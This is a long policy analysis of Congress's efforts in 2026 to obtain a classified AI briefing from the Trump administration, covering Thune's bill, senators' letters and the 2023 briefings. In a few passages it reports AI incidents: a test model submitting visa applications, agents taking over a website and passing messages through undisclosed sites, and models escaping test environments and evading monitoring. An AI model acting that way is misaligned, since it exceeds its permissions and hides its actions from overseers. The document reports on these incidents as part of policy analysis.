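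The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last two topics go beyond the cyber tests that Trump ordered in June. A good report could fill in much of what the executive order left out, but nobody has promised to share it with senators or the public.

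The members were more forceful about incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they warned AI companies that week that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and that their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, and Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. A few days later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the group as focusing on how to use current law to make companies behave responsibly.

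This work overlaps with two subjects Schumer had raised. Kupor's committee covers the kind of infrastructure Schumer wanted the government to protect, and Michael's warning system could give officials information about unreleased models that the testing framework might miss. None of the committees is specifically about keeping chips or other American technology from China.

Officials do not appear to have presented the Super Intelligence Force as an answer to Schumer. Trump announced it three weeks after Schumer's statement, but also days after the accord, which the group is now responsible for carrying out. The heads of AI companies had been calling for action, and their models had been involved in a run of incidents. Any of these is at least as likely an explanation as a request from the opposition's leader in the Senate.

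The group also has no announced duty to report to Congress. Its charter could contain one, but the text does not appear to be public. Clayton's other job, as director of national intelligence, may matter more. He oversees the agencies that know most about foreign hackers and China's military, and directors regularly testify before the congressional intelligence committees. So from October the administration had an obvious person to lead the kind of briefing Schumer wanted, if it chose to give one.

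The group's most concrete step so far came on 3 December, when its leaders and the heads of AI companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. One is for companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Good auditors could find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose. But the companies would choose their own auditors under an unenforceable accord, and senators would still depend on the companies or the administration to learn what the auditors found.

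## The Senate Republican leadership's position: some guardrails and a light touch

Neither Majority Leader John Thune nor any other Senate Republican leader appears to have replied publicly to Schumer's request for a briefing, though they may have discussed it privately. Thune spoke to reporters about AI on the day of Schumer's statement and the next day, and gave Axios an interview on the subject nine days later. In the published accounts, he talks about his own bill, Trump and China, but does not agree to a briefing, refuse one or suggest a date.

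Schumer had addressed the administration, which would have to supply the officials, so Thune's silence was not a refusal. Still, a majority leader can do a lot to arrange a briefing. When Schumer held the job, he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, arranged three AI briefings for all senators, one of them classified, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*. Thune could have supported the request or offered a time. The House was about to leave, but the Senate expected to be in Washington for three weeks before the election, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

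Other Senate Republicans do not seem to have been pressing Thune on AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports several senators as saying that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

### What Thune said about AI

On Monday 14 September, his first day back after a five-week break, Thune told reporters that "Congress has a job to do". Asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he said it had "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me". He added that some people were always creating a "worst-case-scenario-type conversation". He wanted a "light touch", and said the United States was in a race with China and AI had "huge upside", Kight and colleagues reported.

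Thune did not fully explain his reasoning, but these remarks are consistent with each other. Only a few American companies make frontier models, so Congress could address the worst dangers and leave the rest of the industry alone. Heavy rules might slow those companies while Chinese developers, whom Congress cannot regulate, kept going. A senator can accept all this without believing that AI will probably kill everyone, just as one can support safety rules for nuclear plants without expecting a meltdown.

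He overstated the case when he said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Almost any requirement takes some of a developer's time or money. A more defensible claim is that well-chosen rules would be a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

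### How far he differed from Trump

Thune and Trump disagreed about whether the danger was real and whether Congress should act on it. Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and wanted to control AI policy himself. Thune told Axios, "I do think that the threats are real" (Kight, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026).

They agreed on quite a lot, though. Both worried about losing ground to China and distrusted much of the alarm about AI. Thune complained of "fear mongering" in the same interview. Both wanted companies to do most of the work of making AI safe. Thune's bill, like Trump's executive order, let developers choose whether to have their models tested before release. Thune did not publicly criticize how the administration was handling AI.

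Thune also thought Trump could be persuaded. The two had spoken privately a few weeks before the interview, and Thune described the president as "not really dug in" against guardrails. He believed Trump was partly reacting to public "paranoia and noise" and mainly preferred that companies, rather than Congress or the administration, work out how to secure their systems.

The evidence for this is mixed. On 14 September Trump said the government already had enough power over AI companies, which suggested to Rozen that he would not sign a bill with new rules. On 29 September he and the heads of AI companies signed their voluntary accord, which left open writing its commitments into law later. That gives Thune some support, but the accord did not commit Trump to anything. When asked that day why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding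 people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Thune needed Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. This may help explain why Thune said nothing about the briefing, although he never gave it as a reason. He could have found it harder to win Trump over in private if he had joined the Democratic leader in publicly demanding, seven weeks before an election, that the administration explain itself.

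### What the bill would require

Thune was working on his bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. It built on an AI bill from Thune and Klobuchar that the committee approved in the previous Congress. Most of what is known about the unpublished new text comes from Thune's description and from anonymous aides and lobbyists.

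Thune told Kight that the bill would make companies responsible for reducing the risks of their AI. They would have to report serious risks from frontier models and produce plans for dealing with them.

The negotiators were also considering tougher terms. The bill would impose a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

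A lot would depend on the meaning of "reasonable", and Rozen could not find a definition. A developer might satisfy a weak version of the duty by running a few tests of its own, while a strict version could require it to hold a model back until it had fixed a dangerous flaw.

The bill's power to block models goes further than anything in Trump's executive order, but the bill would still be a light touch for most of the industry because it would apply to very few models. It could be quite heavy for the leading companies, though officials might rarely use the power.

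The senators had not settled who would do the testing or whether developers could refuse it. In mid-September Klobuchar said she wanted to require developers to test their models with government experts. On 23 September Thune said that testing before release was still optional in the bill and that Democrats wanted to make it mandatory. One possible compromise, which the negotiators may or may not have considered, would be to keep routine testing optional but send in auditors when officials had a specific concern.

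### How the talks stalled

On 10 September, Gold reported that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a "rocky road ahead" because the two sides disagreed about how far to go, though the bill was still the most likely route to action that year.

Before the August recess, Cruz called off a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He said he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In September he said the committee might hold a markup after all.

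Thune spoke to Klobuchar about the bill on the evening of Saturday 12 September, and on Monday he said he hoped to reintroduce it soon. On Tuesday he said he still thought it was the "right approach", but "we'll see" whether it got "any traction". Roll Call reported that John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters he did not see a solution ready for a vote, citing the short time available and other priorities.

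Besides testing, the main disagreement was about the Commerce Department. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the department to have the power to write binding AI rules. Thune worried that this would give the executive branch too much power. Cantwell also opposed overriding state laws with a federal standard that was too weak. She was not part of the negotiations, but Klobuchar was trying to win her support before reintroducing the bill.

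Anthropic may also have delayed the bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* cites sources who told Punchbowl that a dispute with the company had put a nearly finished agreement on hold. According to them, Anthropic wanted to require public disclosure of the risks from AI systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek court injunctions. This account is second-hand, and the Democrats' objections might have stopped the bill on their own.

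By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election, and Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a stricter bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily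 or in a closed manner", and that he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar, Roll Call reported.

Democrats then worked on their own plans. In October, Cantwell published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. After the election, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). If they expected to run the Senate from January, they had less reason to accept optional testing in December.

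Thune's bill does not appear to have been reintroduced by early December. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and his was not among them. Like the draft his group had discussed, all three would let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws.

### Which should come first, the bill or the briefing?

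Neither Thune nor Schumer is known to have publicly compared the bill with the briefing, so any account of what they might have said is inference.

A majority leader could reasonably think the bill mattered more than a briefing, which lasts an hour or two and gives the government no new powers. A law could make companies report serious risks for years, and it might give officials better information than a voluntary scheme would.

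Thune may also have felt less need for a briefing than most of his colleagues. He had chaired the Commerce Committee and worked on AI bills for years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called him to discuss AI safety before publishing his September essay, a call few senators could expect.

Schumer's side could reply that the other senators would have to vote on the bill too. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Thune could not pass his with Republicans alone. The senators' biggest disagreement, over whether to make testing mandatory as the Democrats wanted, was also partly about facts that the administration had and they did not. Thune would have a better case for leaving testing optional if every major developer had agreed to take part in the voluntary framework, and a weaker one if any had refused or had released a model despite officials' concerns.

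Even senators writing bills about AI testing may not have known much about what testing the government was doing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. "I think the administration is doing some of this informally," Hawley said on 15 September, according to Roll Call. He approved, but wanted "a little more process around it".

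The bill would also have left much of Schumer's request unaddressed. No reported provision deals with keeping advanced chips from China or protecting hospitals and water systems from cyberattacks.

Whether the Commerce Department should write binding rules depends largely on how much senators trust the executive branch, and a briefing might not change that. Opponents of a bill could also use a promised briefing as an excuse to delay it. But Thune could have pursued both the briefing and his bill. The briefing would have taken one afternoon of the three weeks the Senate had left before the election, and the Commerce Committee did not use any of that time to mark up the bill.

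## Whether the briefing took place and what senators were told by other means

As of early December 2026, the briefing had very probably not taken place. No known news report or public statement shows that the administration gave all senators a classified briefing on AI after 14 September or agreed to a date for one. Schumer's announcement did not mention a scheduled meeting, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*.

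This is not conclusive, because the press could have missed a passing remark in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of what senators say on the floor, or a notice from a party leader's office. But a meeting to which 100 senators are invited is hard to hide, and the classified AI briefing in July 2023 left many public records.

### How the 2023 briefing became public

On 6 June 2023, five weeks before the classified session, Schumer, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young told senators that it would cover how the American military and the country's adversaries were using AI, Axios (2023) reported that day. The Washington Examiner's *White House to give classified AI briefing to senators* later reported that the session would be held on Tuesday at 3 p.m. in a secure room in the Capitol.

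After the briefing, Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, told Fox News Digital, in a report republished by the Starkville Daily News, that China's military use of AI was "very existential". The next day Schumer called the session a "candid, wake up call". Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* put attendance at about 70 senators and named the officials who spoke, including the deputy defense secretary and the director of national intelligence.

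A similar meeting in the autumn of 2026 would have attracted more attention than that, because reporters in the Capitol were already asking senators about AI and an election was coming. Schumer also had a reason to publicize any briefing. He could have claimed credit for a good one, and he had attacked the administration's briefings on Iran when he thought they were poor.

The silence is much weaker evidence of what happened to his request. Schumer is not known to have complained of a refusal, although he had complained within a day when he was kept waiting over Iran. He may have dropped the matter, pursued it privately, or decided to wait for an election he hoped would make him majority leader again.

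Lack of time is only a partial explanation. If the administration had needed the same five weeks' notice as in 2023, the briefing would have fallen on about 19 October, when senators were away campaigning. But officials briefed the Senate on the Iran strikes within days, and Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies at the White House on 29 September, 15 days after Schumer's statement.

### The letter that came first

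The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August wanted answers within 30 days of receipt, so the deadline fell in early September. No reply is public, and it is unclear whether they got a private one.

The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the letter, which contains nine requests. The senators asked about the legal basis for restricting models, which agencies would decide, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release, and whether independent experts could help design the government's tests.

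In one request about informal pressure, the senators asked what legal authority officials had for getting a company to change a model, especially if they mentioned possible export controls or another penalty, and how they recorded such changes. This question was more searching than any of Schumer's. A developer that changes its model because an official has mentioned export controls is not really taking part in a voluntary scheme, and nobody outside the conversation would know about the pressure.

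The senators' questions overlapped a lot with Schumer's question about testing, but much less with his questions about China and cyber defense. On China, they asked about customers turning to Chinese models, not about chips. On cyber defense, they asked how the administration would avoid cutting off critical infrastructure operators from advanced models.

As an example of why that access matters, they wrote that during the July breach, the company under attack had to use a Chinese model to investigate because an American model's refusals got in the way. This is better evidence that developers' safeguards can be too strict than that the government's orders were unpredictable. The senators, however, thought companies might be overcorrecting because they did not know what officials would tolerate.

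In the letter, the senators also describe how the June order against Anthropic ended. The Commerce Department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiations. The senators say the department first cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding". If that description was accurate, the government had caused a worldwide shutdown over what may have been a fairly small flaw. It may also have known something more serious that it could not disclose, and a classified briefing could clear this up.

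The five senators wrote that export controls are a power Congress delegated to the executive branch, so the administration had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used them. The same argument supports Schumer's question about chips.

Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Members of those committees see more classified material than most senators. She still had to ask by letter, which suggests that the committees had not given her good answers, or at least none she could use in public.

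The administration finished its testing framework on the day the senators wrote. Publishing it might have answered several of their questions, but three days later Fortune (2026) reported that there were no plans to release it. This made a full public answer unlikely, although it was not a reply to the senators.

### Bernie Sanders's private briefing

The briefing Sanders had arranged went ahead two days after Schumer's statement. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, had reported that it would run from 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 September. Geoffrey Hinton attended and warned as he left that perhaps a year remained to set limits on AI, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Greek for "artificial intelligence").

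Little else about the meeting is public. Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were also due to speak. It is unclear which senators came or whether many Republicans attended, although Sanders had billed the meeting as bipartisan.

No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts this with Schumer's 2023 forums, where technology executives discussed what rules they could accept, and describes the three speakers as having "no direct stake" in how the rules are written. That is fair if it means a commercial stake, but Tegmark's institute campaigns on AI risk, so senators heard from an advocate as well as researchers.

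Cotra may have had the most to add to what senators could read in the newspapers, since she had investigated the Hugging Face breach herself. The Next Web reports that no monitoring system caught OpenAI's agents taking over the German website, and that two outside researchers discovered the takeover by searching the internet. In the week before the briefing, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages.

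Independent researchers might well have known more about this subject than the government did. They could tell senators what the models had done, which is relevant to Schumer's question about testing, but they could not say how the government had tested the models. Nothing public suggests that the speakers discussed chip exports or plans to protect hospitals and power grids.

In a separate dispute that week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down an AI system that looked dangerous, but a fellow Republican blocked the attempt with a single objection. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN such a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. The objection was to the bill, so it does not show how senators reacted to Hinton behind closed doors.

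On 23 September, a week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The briefing probably had little influence on the bill, because Sanders already backed legislation in August to pause AI development. A change of position by a senator who had doubted the danger before hearing Hinton would be stronger evidence that the briefing had an effect, but no senator is known to have reported one.

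If Hinton's estimate is right, waiting until early January for a briefing from the administration would use up nearly a third of that year.

### Three more letters to the administration

Both Republicans who helped Schumer arrange the 2023 briefings wrote to the administration within a month of his statement, but neither is known to have supported his request for a new briefing.

Todd Young wrote first, on 24 September, to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Gold reported that Young asked for formal discussions between AI developers, cyber experts and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. His concern about attacks on hospitals and electric grids was close to Schumer's third question, but he wanted companies and experts to talk to officials rather than officials to inform senators.

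Young's approach makes sense if the administration did not yet understand the threat well. Senators might then have learned little from a September briefing except that officials had few answers, which would have been worth knowing. But senators would not necessarily hear about the discussions Young proposed.

Rubio is not known to have replied publicly. Trump met the heads of the AI companies five days after Young wrote, but probably not because of Young's letter. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already said on 15 September that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House, according to Roll Call. The Super Intelligence Force began working with companies in October. Together, the meeting and this work may have given Young some of what he wanted.

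The next letter, which Gold reported on 6 October, came from two Democratic senators, one of them apparently Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. They asked about the industry's influence on the testing framework. Their question concerned only the first of Schumer's subjects and was narrower than his question about how the framework worked.

Senators had some grounds for suspicion. A source had told Fortune in August that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Without the text, senators could not tell whether those companies had fixed impractical details or weakened the tests.

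No reply to the two Democrats' letter is public. Gold saw the letter as the latest sign that Democrats were keeping up a "sustained push for answers". That is modest evidence that earlier requests had not gotten them the answers they wanted. It is consistent with no briefing having taken place but does not prove it, since a senator could have heard a secret account of the framework and still wanted a public one.

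On 13 October, Rounds and Maria Cantwell released the third letter, addressed to Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

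That number is alarming, but it covers a wide range of behavior. A model that works around a minor restriction is a much smaller problem than one that breaks into another company's network, and the senators' figure does not separate the two. Government testers could help sort the incidents if companies shared the details.

Cantwell and Rounds mostly made recommendations. They wanted the government's AI safety center to have enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They wanted the center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models for serious national security risks, with additional testing by qualified outsiders. They also wanted the government to use AI to defend against cyberattacks.

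The recommendations covered two of Schumer's subjects, testing and cyber defense, but not chip exports to China. Recommendations don't require an answer in the way questions do, so Clayton could have adopted all of them without telling senators how the existing tests worked, or rejected them without explaining why. No public reply is known.

Rounds may have had less need than Schumer to ask questions in public, because he chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity and could invite officials to a closed session of his own. Cantwell, as the ranking minority member of a committee, did not have that power.

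### Classified briefings for committees

A secret briefing for a single committee is much harder to rule out. The intelligence committees normally meet behind closed doors, and a session for a dozen or so members may never be reported. There appears to be no public record of a classified AI briefing for a Senate committee between mid-September and early December, but this is weak evidence that none took place.

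Classified AI briefings can become public through congressional staff. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave one to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, and a committee aide told a reporter about them. The briefings covered what the newest models meant for the security of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), they also touched on a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" efforts to copy American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

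Those subjects are close to two of Schumer's. OpenAI said it had also briefed Senate committees that week, though it is unclear whether those sessions were classified. So some senators, or at least their staff, had probably heard a company's account of the cyber risks months before Schumer spoke.

These briefings were a poor substitute for what Schumer wanted. The companies gave them, and a company can explain what its model does but has no authority to commit the government to a plan for protecting hospitals. The briefings also took place before the Hugging Face breach and before Trump ordered the testing framework, so they could not have covered either.

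Committee briefings also spread information unevenly. By September, a few senators may have known a good deal about AI while most of those who would vote on a bill did not. The administration may have answered all three of Schumer's questions for the Intelligence Committee that autumn, but he had asked for a briefing for all 100 senators.

### What the election changed

After the election on 3 November, Democrats expected to control the Senate from January. They had won in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, according to John Hickenlooper's letter of 19 November (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). They need 51 seats for a majority because a Republican vice president breaks ties.

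Even the 56 seats that Hickenlooper thought possible would fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need. A briefing needs no vote, so it is one of the easier things for a new majority to arrange. The next majority leader will be able to invite every senator to one, as Schumer did in 2023.

The administration would still decide whether to send anyone. In 2023 Schumer invited officials from a Democratic administration, which had little reason to refuse him. From January a Democratic leader will be dealing with Trump, who has insisted that AI needs no control other than his own.

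But refusing would carry more risk for the administration. Democrats will chair the committees, so they can call public hearings on the same questions and seek subpoenas if officials stay away. They will also decide when the Senate votes on Trump's nominees and have more say over agencies' budgets. The administration might therefore prefer a closed meeting to a televised hearing. It could also fight a subpoena for months, so the new majority would be wise to try an invitation first.

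Schumer may not be the one to send it, since it is unclear whether Democrats have chosen him or Chris Van Hollen as majority leader. In his letter, Hickenlooper credited Schumer with the election gains but complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI, and called for an open discussion among Democrats about who should lead. He did not mention the September request. He suggested a select committee on AI, which would keep senators informed for longer than one briefing would, though mainly its own members.

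The choice of leader may not matter much for the briefing, because Schumer has already asked for one and Van Hollen has also called for Congress to act. In late November, after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely, Van Hollen said "inaction is not an option" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

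Three other senators spoke out at the same time. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and "independent examiners" inside the companies immediately, and Sanders again called for a pause. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until next year. In the remarks Mills quotes, all four demanded action, and none repeated the request for a classified briefing.

Schatz's complaint also applies to the briefing, because it could be held before the new Congress begins. Thune remains majority leader until January, and the administration could make officials available in December, though there is no public sign that it will.

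Officials may also have a new reason to delay, because the Super Intelligence Force has until 12 February to finish its work and they could ask senators to wait for its report. A Democratic majority leader could reasonably agree to wait for the group's recommendations, but not for an account of how the government has been testing models since August.

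## Whether a classified briefing was the right instrument

Nobody seems to have publicly criticized Schumer for asking that the briefing be classified. But other Democrats who were just as worried about AI asked for different things that summer and autumn. Some wanted the administration to publish its testing framework, others wanted AI executives to testify in public, and more than 100 House members wanted Congress to stay in Washington and pass a law.

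### What senators gain and lose from secrecy

At a classified briefing for all senators, members of both parties hear the same facts, which helps when a bill needs votes from both. Briefings for single committees leave most senators out. Senators can also press an official who gives a vague answer, which is harder to do by letter.

People may also speak more frankly in a small meeting. In 2023 Schumer formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators wanted the experts they invited to the Senate to challenge one another in a "candid and productive manner".

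But officials can be as evasive in a classified briefing as anywhere else, and Schumer's complaints about the Iran briefings show that he knew this.

The main drawback of a classified briefing is that senators can't repeat the secret parts. When they disagree about what they heard, as Tom Cotton and Chris Murphy did after the 2025 briefing on Iran, voters can't tell who is right. Senators might also become more cautious about discussing public reports on the subject, for fear of confirming something secret.

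A briefing also doesn't oblige anyone to act. The best evidence on whether briefings lead to laws comes from 2023, when Schumer was majority leader and could arrange a briefing himself.

### The three briefings of 2023

In June 2023 the four senators invited all their colleagues to three briefings on AI, the Senate's first for all its members. The first briefing was to cover the state of the technology, and the second where it was going and how the United States could stay ahead. The third, on military uses, would be classified. Schumer told the Senate that its members needed to develop expertise on AI and had an obligation to do so.

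Sources disagree about the order of the briefings. The working group later wrote that they culminated in the classified one, which matches the original plan. But just after the classified session on 11 July, Defense Daily called it the second of three. *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* (Elkind, 2023) also reports that Schumer had promised more sessions. Defense Daily is probably right about the order, and the working group may have meant only that the classified briefing was the most important.

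The speakers included Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary; Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office; and Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, who ran the agency that analyzes satellite images. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was on the advance list of speakers. This was a good mix because Hicks and Haines were senior enough to speak for their organizations and Martell worked on AI full time.

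About 70 senators came. That is a high turnout for an afternoon meeting on a subject with no vote coming up, but about 30 missed it, even though Schumer had urged everyone to attend.

Schumer told reporters afterwards that what he had learned was "eye-opening". Elkind reports in *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of ‘existential’ threat* that senators of both parties mostly came out confident about America's position in AI, though China's military use of AI had alarmed Eric Schmitt.

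These remarks suggest that senators thought the briefing was worthwhile, but they are weak evidence of how much anyone learned. Schumer's are especially weak because he had organized the briefing. The public also learned almost nothing from the remarks about what the officials had said.

### What came of the briefings

In the autumn of 2023, the working group held a series of "AI Insight Forums" and invited all senators. The Associated Press counted eight forums, but the working group's report lists nine by topic, including one on safeguarding against AI risks and one on national security. More than 150 experts took part. Max Tegmark, who spoke at Bernie Sanders's briefing three years later, attended the second forum.

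Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first forum, on 13 September, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. The meeting was private, but Schumer said afterwards that he had asked everyone there whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI and "every single person raised their hand" (Jalonick, 2024, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*). This agreement was limited, because people who think the government should have some role can still disagree about every rule it might make.

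The forums were still a better source of public information than the classified briefing, because the working group published the participants' names and links to their written statements.

The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy. They wanted federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, though Jalonick described the figure as a three-year total.

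They were much vaguer about dangerous models. They encouraged the Senate's committees to work out when the government should require developers to test a model before releasing it, and to develop a way of deciding "when, or if" to put export controls on powerful AI systems.

In September 2026, Democrats and Republicans in Congress were still arguing about whether AI testing should be mandatory. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models without any guidance from Congress on when that was appropriate.

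The roadmap also covered the problem that led to Schumer's request. The four senators encouraged the executive branch to give Congress updates on its AI work "in a timely fashion and on an ongoing basis". This was only a suggestion, and a new administration took office eight months later.

The roadmap disappointed some people who had taken part in the forums. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, had attended the second forum. She told Jalonick when the roadmap came out that it was "not enough to focus on investment and innovation" and that the country needed guardrails. The European Union had given final approval to its AI Act two months earlier.

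The working group left the writing of bills to the committees. The day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee voted on three bills about AI in elections, one of which would have banned deceptive AI content meant to influence federal races. Schumer called them among the Senate's "highest priorities", but none became law in that Congress, and Congress did not pass the emergency spending either. That November, a group of organizations was still urging Schumer and the other party leaders to take "swift and decisive action" on AI in the two months they had left, according to SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024).

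Congress has passed some narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had supported considering such legislation, but senators had little need for a classified briefing to see the case for it. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release.

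### What 2023 can and cannot show

The 2023 briefings were popular with senators, but no major AI law followed. When the four senators announced them, Axios wrote that a classified session brought "a new level of seriousness" to Congress's work on AI, but that making consequential policy would be difficult.

Nobody knows what Congress would have done without the briefings, so the lack of a law does not show that they were useless. Republicans controlled the House, 2024 was an election year, and the working group chose to make recommendations rather than write one big bill. Any of these could have prevented a law, however well informed senators were. The classified session was mostly about military and intelligence uses of AI, so it could not have settled whether developers should have to test their models.

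In 2023, senators had three briefings and nine forums in about six months and still didn't agree on what to require of AI companies. That is some evidence that ignorance was not the main obstacle, and another briefing would probably not have produced an agreement by itself.

The comparison with 2023 is less useful because the political circumstances had changed. In 2023 Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, two Republicans were helping him, and President Biden's officials had strong reasons to cooperate. By September 2026 he was in the minority and was asking an administration of the other party to defend its record.

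This made a briefing much harder to get, but it could also have made it more valuable. In 2023 officials were teaching senators about a new technology, while in 2026 Schumer wanted to know what the government itself was doing. Some of his questions, such as how many models it had tested, had definite answers. Democrats would also have had more reason to challenge Trump's officials than they had to challenge Biden's.

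### Could senators learn about AI by using it?

Senators and their staff can also learn about AI by using it, but Senate offices could not officially use some of the best tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that both chambers had cleared Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work by August 2026, but only the House had cleared Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slowdown, but in September Senate offices were probably still not authorized to use the company's models.

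This gap was real but limited, because each Senate employee could get a free license for either ChatGPT or Gemini, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. It is unclear whether the licenses covered OpenAI's and Google's newest models.

A briefing could not have made up for this. Schumer asked for a briefing for senators, but staff do most of the work of writing bills and preparing questions. Senators could not pass on the classified parts to aides without a security clearance. Listening to officials for an hour or two is also a poor substitute for using a model every day and noticing where it fails.

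Better tools would not have replaced the briefing either. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, told a reporter that he asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. He said "you can sit there and talk to an expert," though one who may not be completely correct. A senator can learn something about what chatbots can do this way, but not whether an unreleased model can break into a power company, or what the government would do if one could.

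Relying on AI tools also creates a conflict of interest. One House Republican aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write lawmakers' questions. If Senate staff prepared for a briefing on AI testing in the same way, they would be using the products of the companies the government was testing.

The Senate is also secretive about its own use of AI. FedScoop reports that the Senate's AI policy is not public, and Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, complained that there was no public list of approved tools. Much less is at stake in the Senate's choice of chatbots than in the government's testing of frontier models, but the Senate could set a better example.

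### Publishing the testing framework

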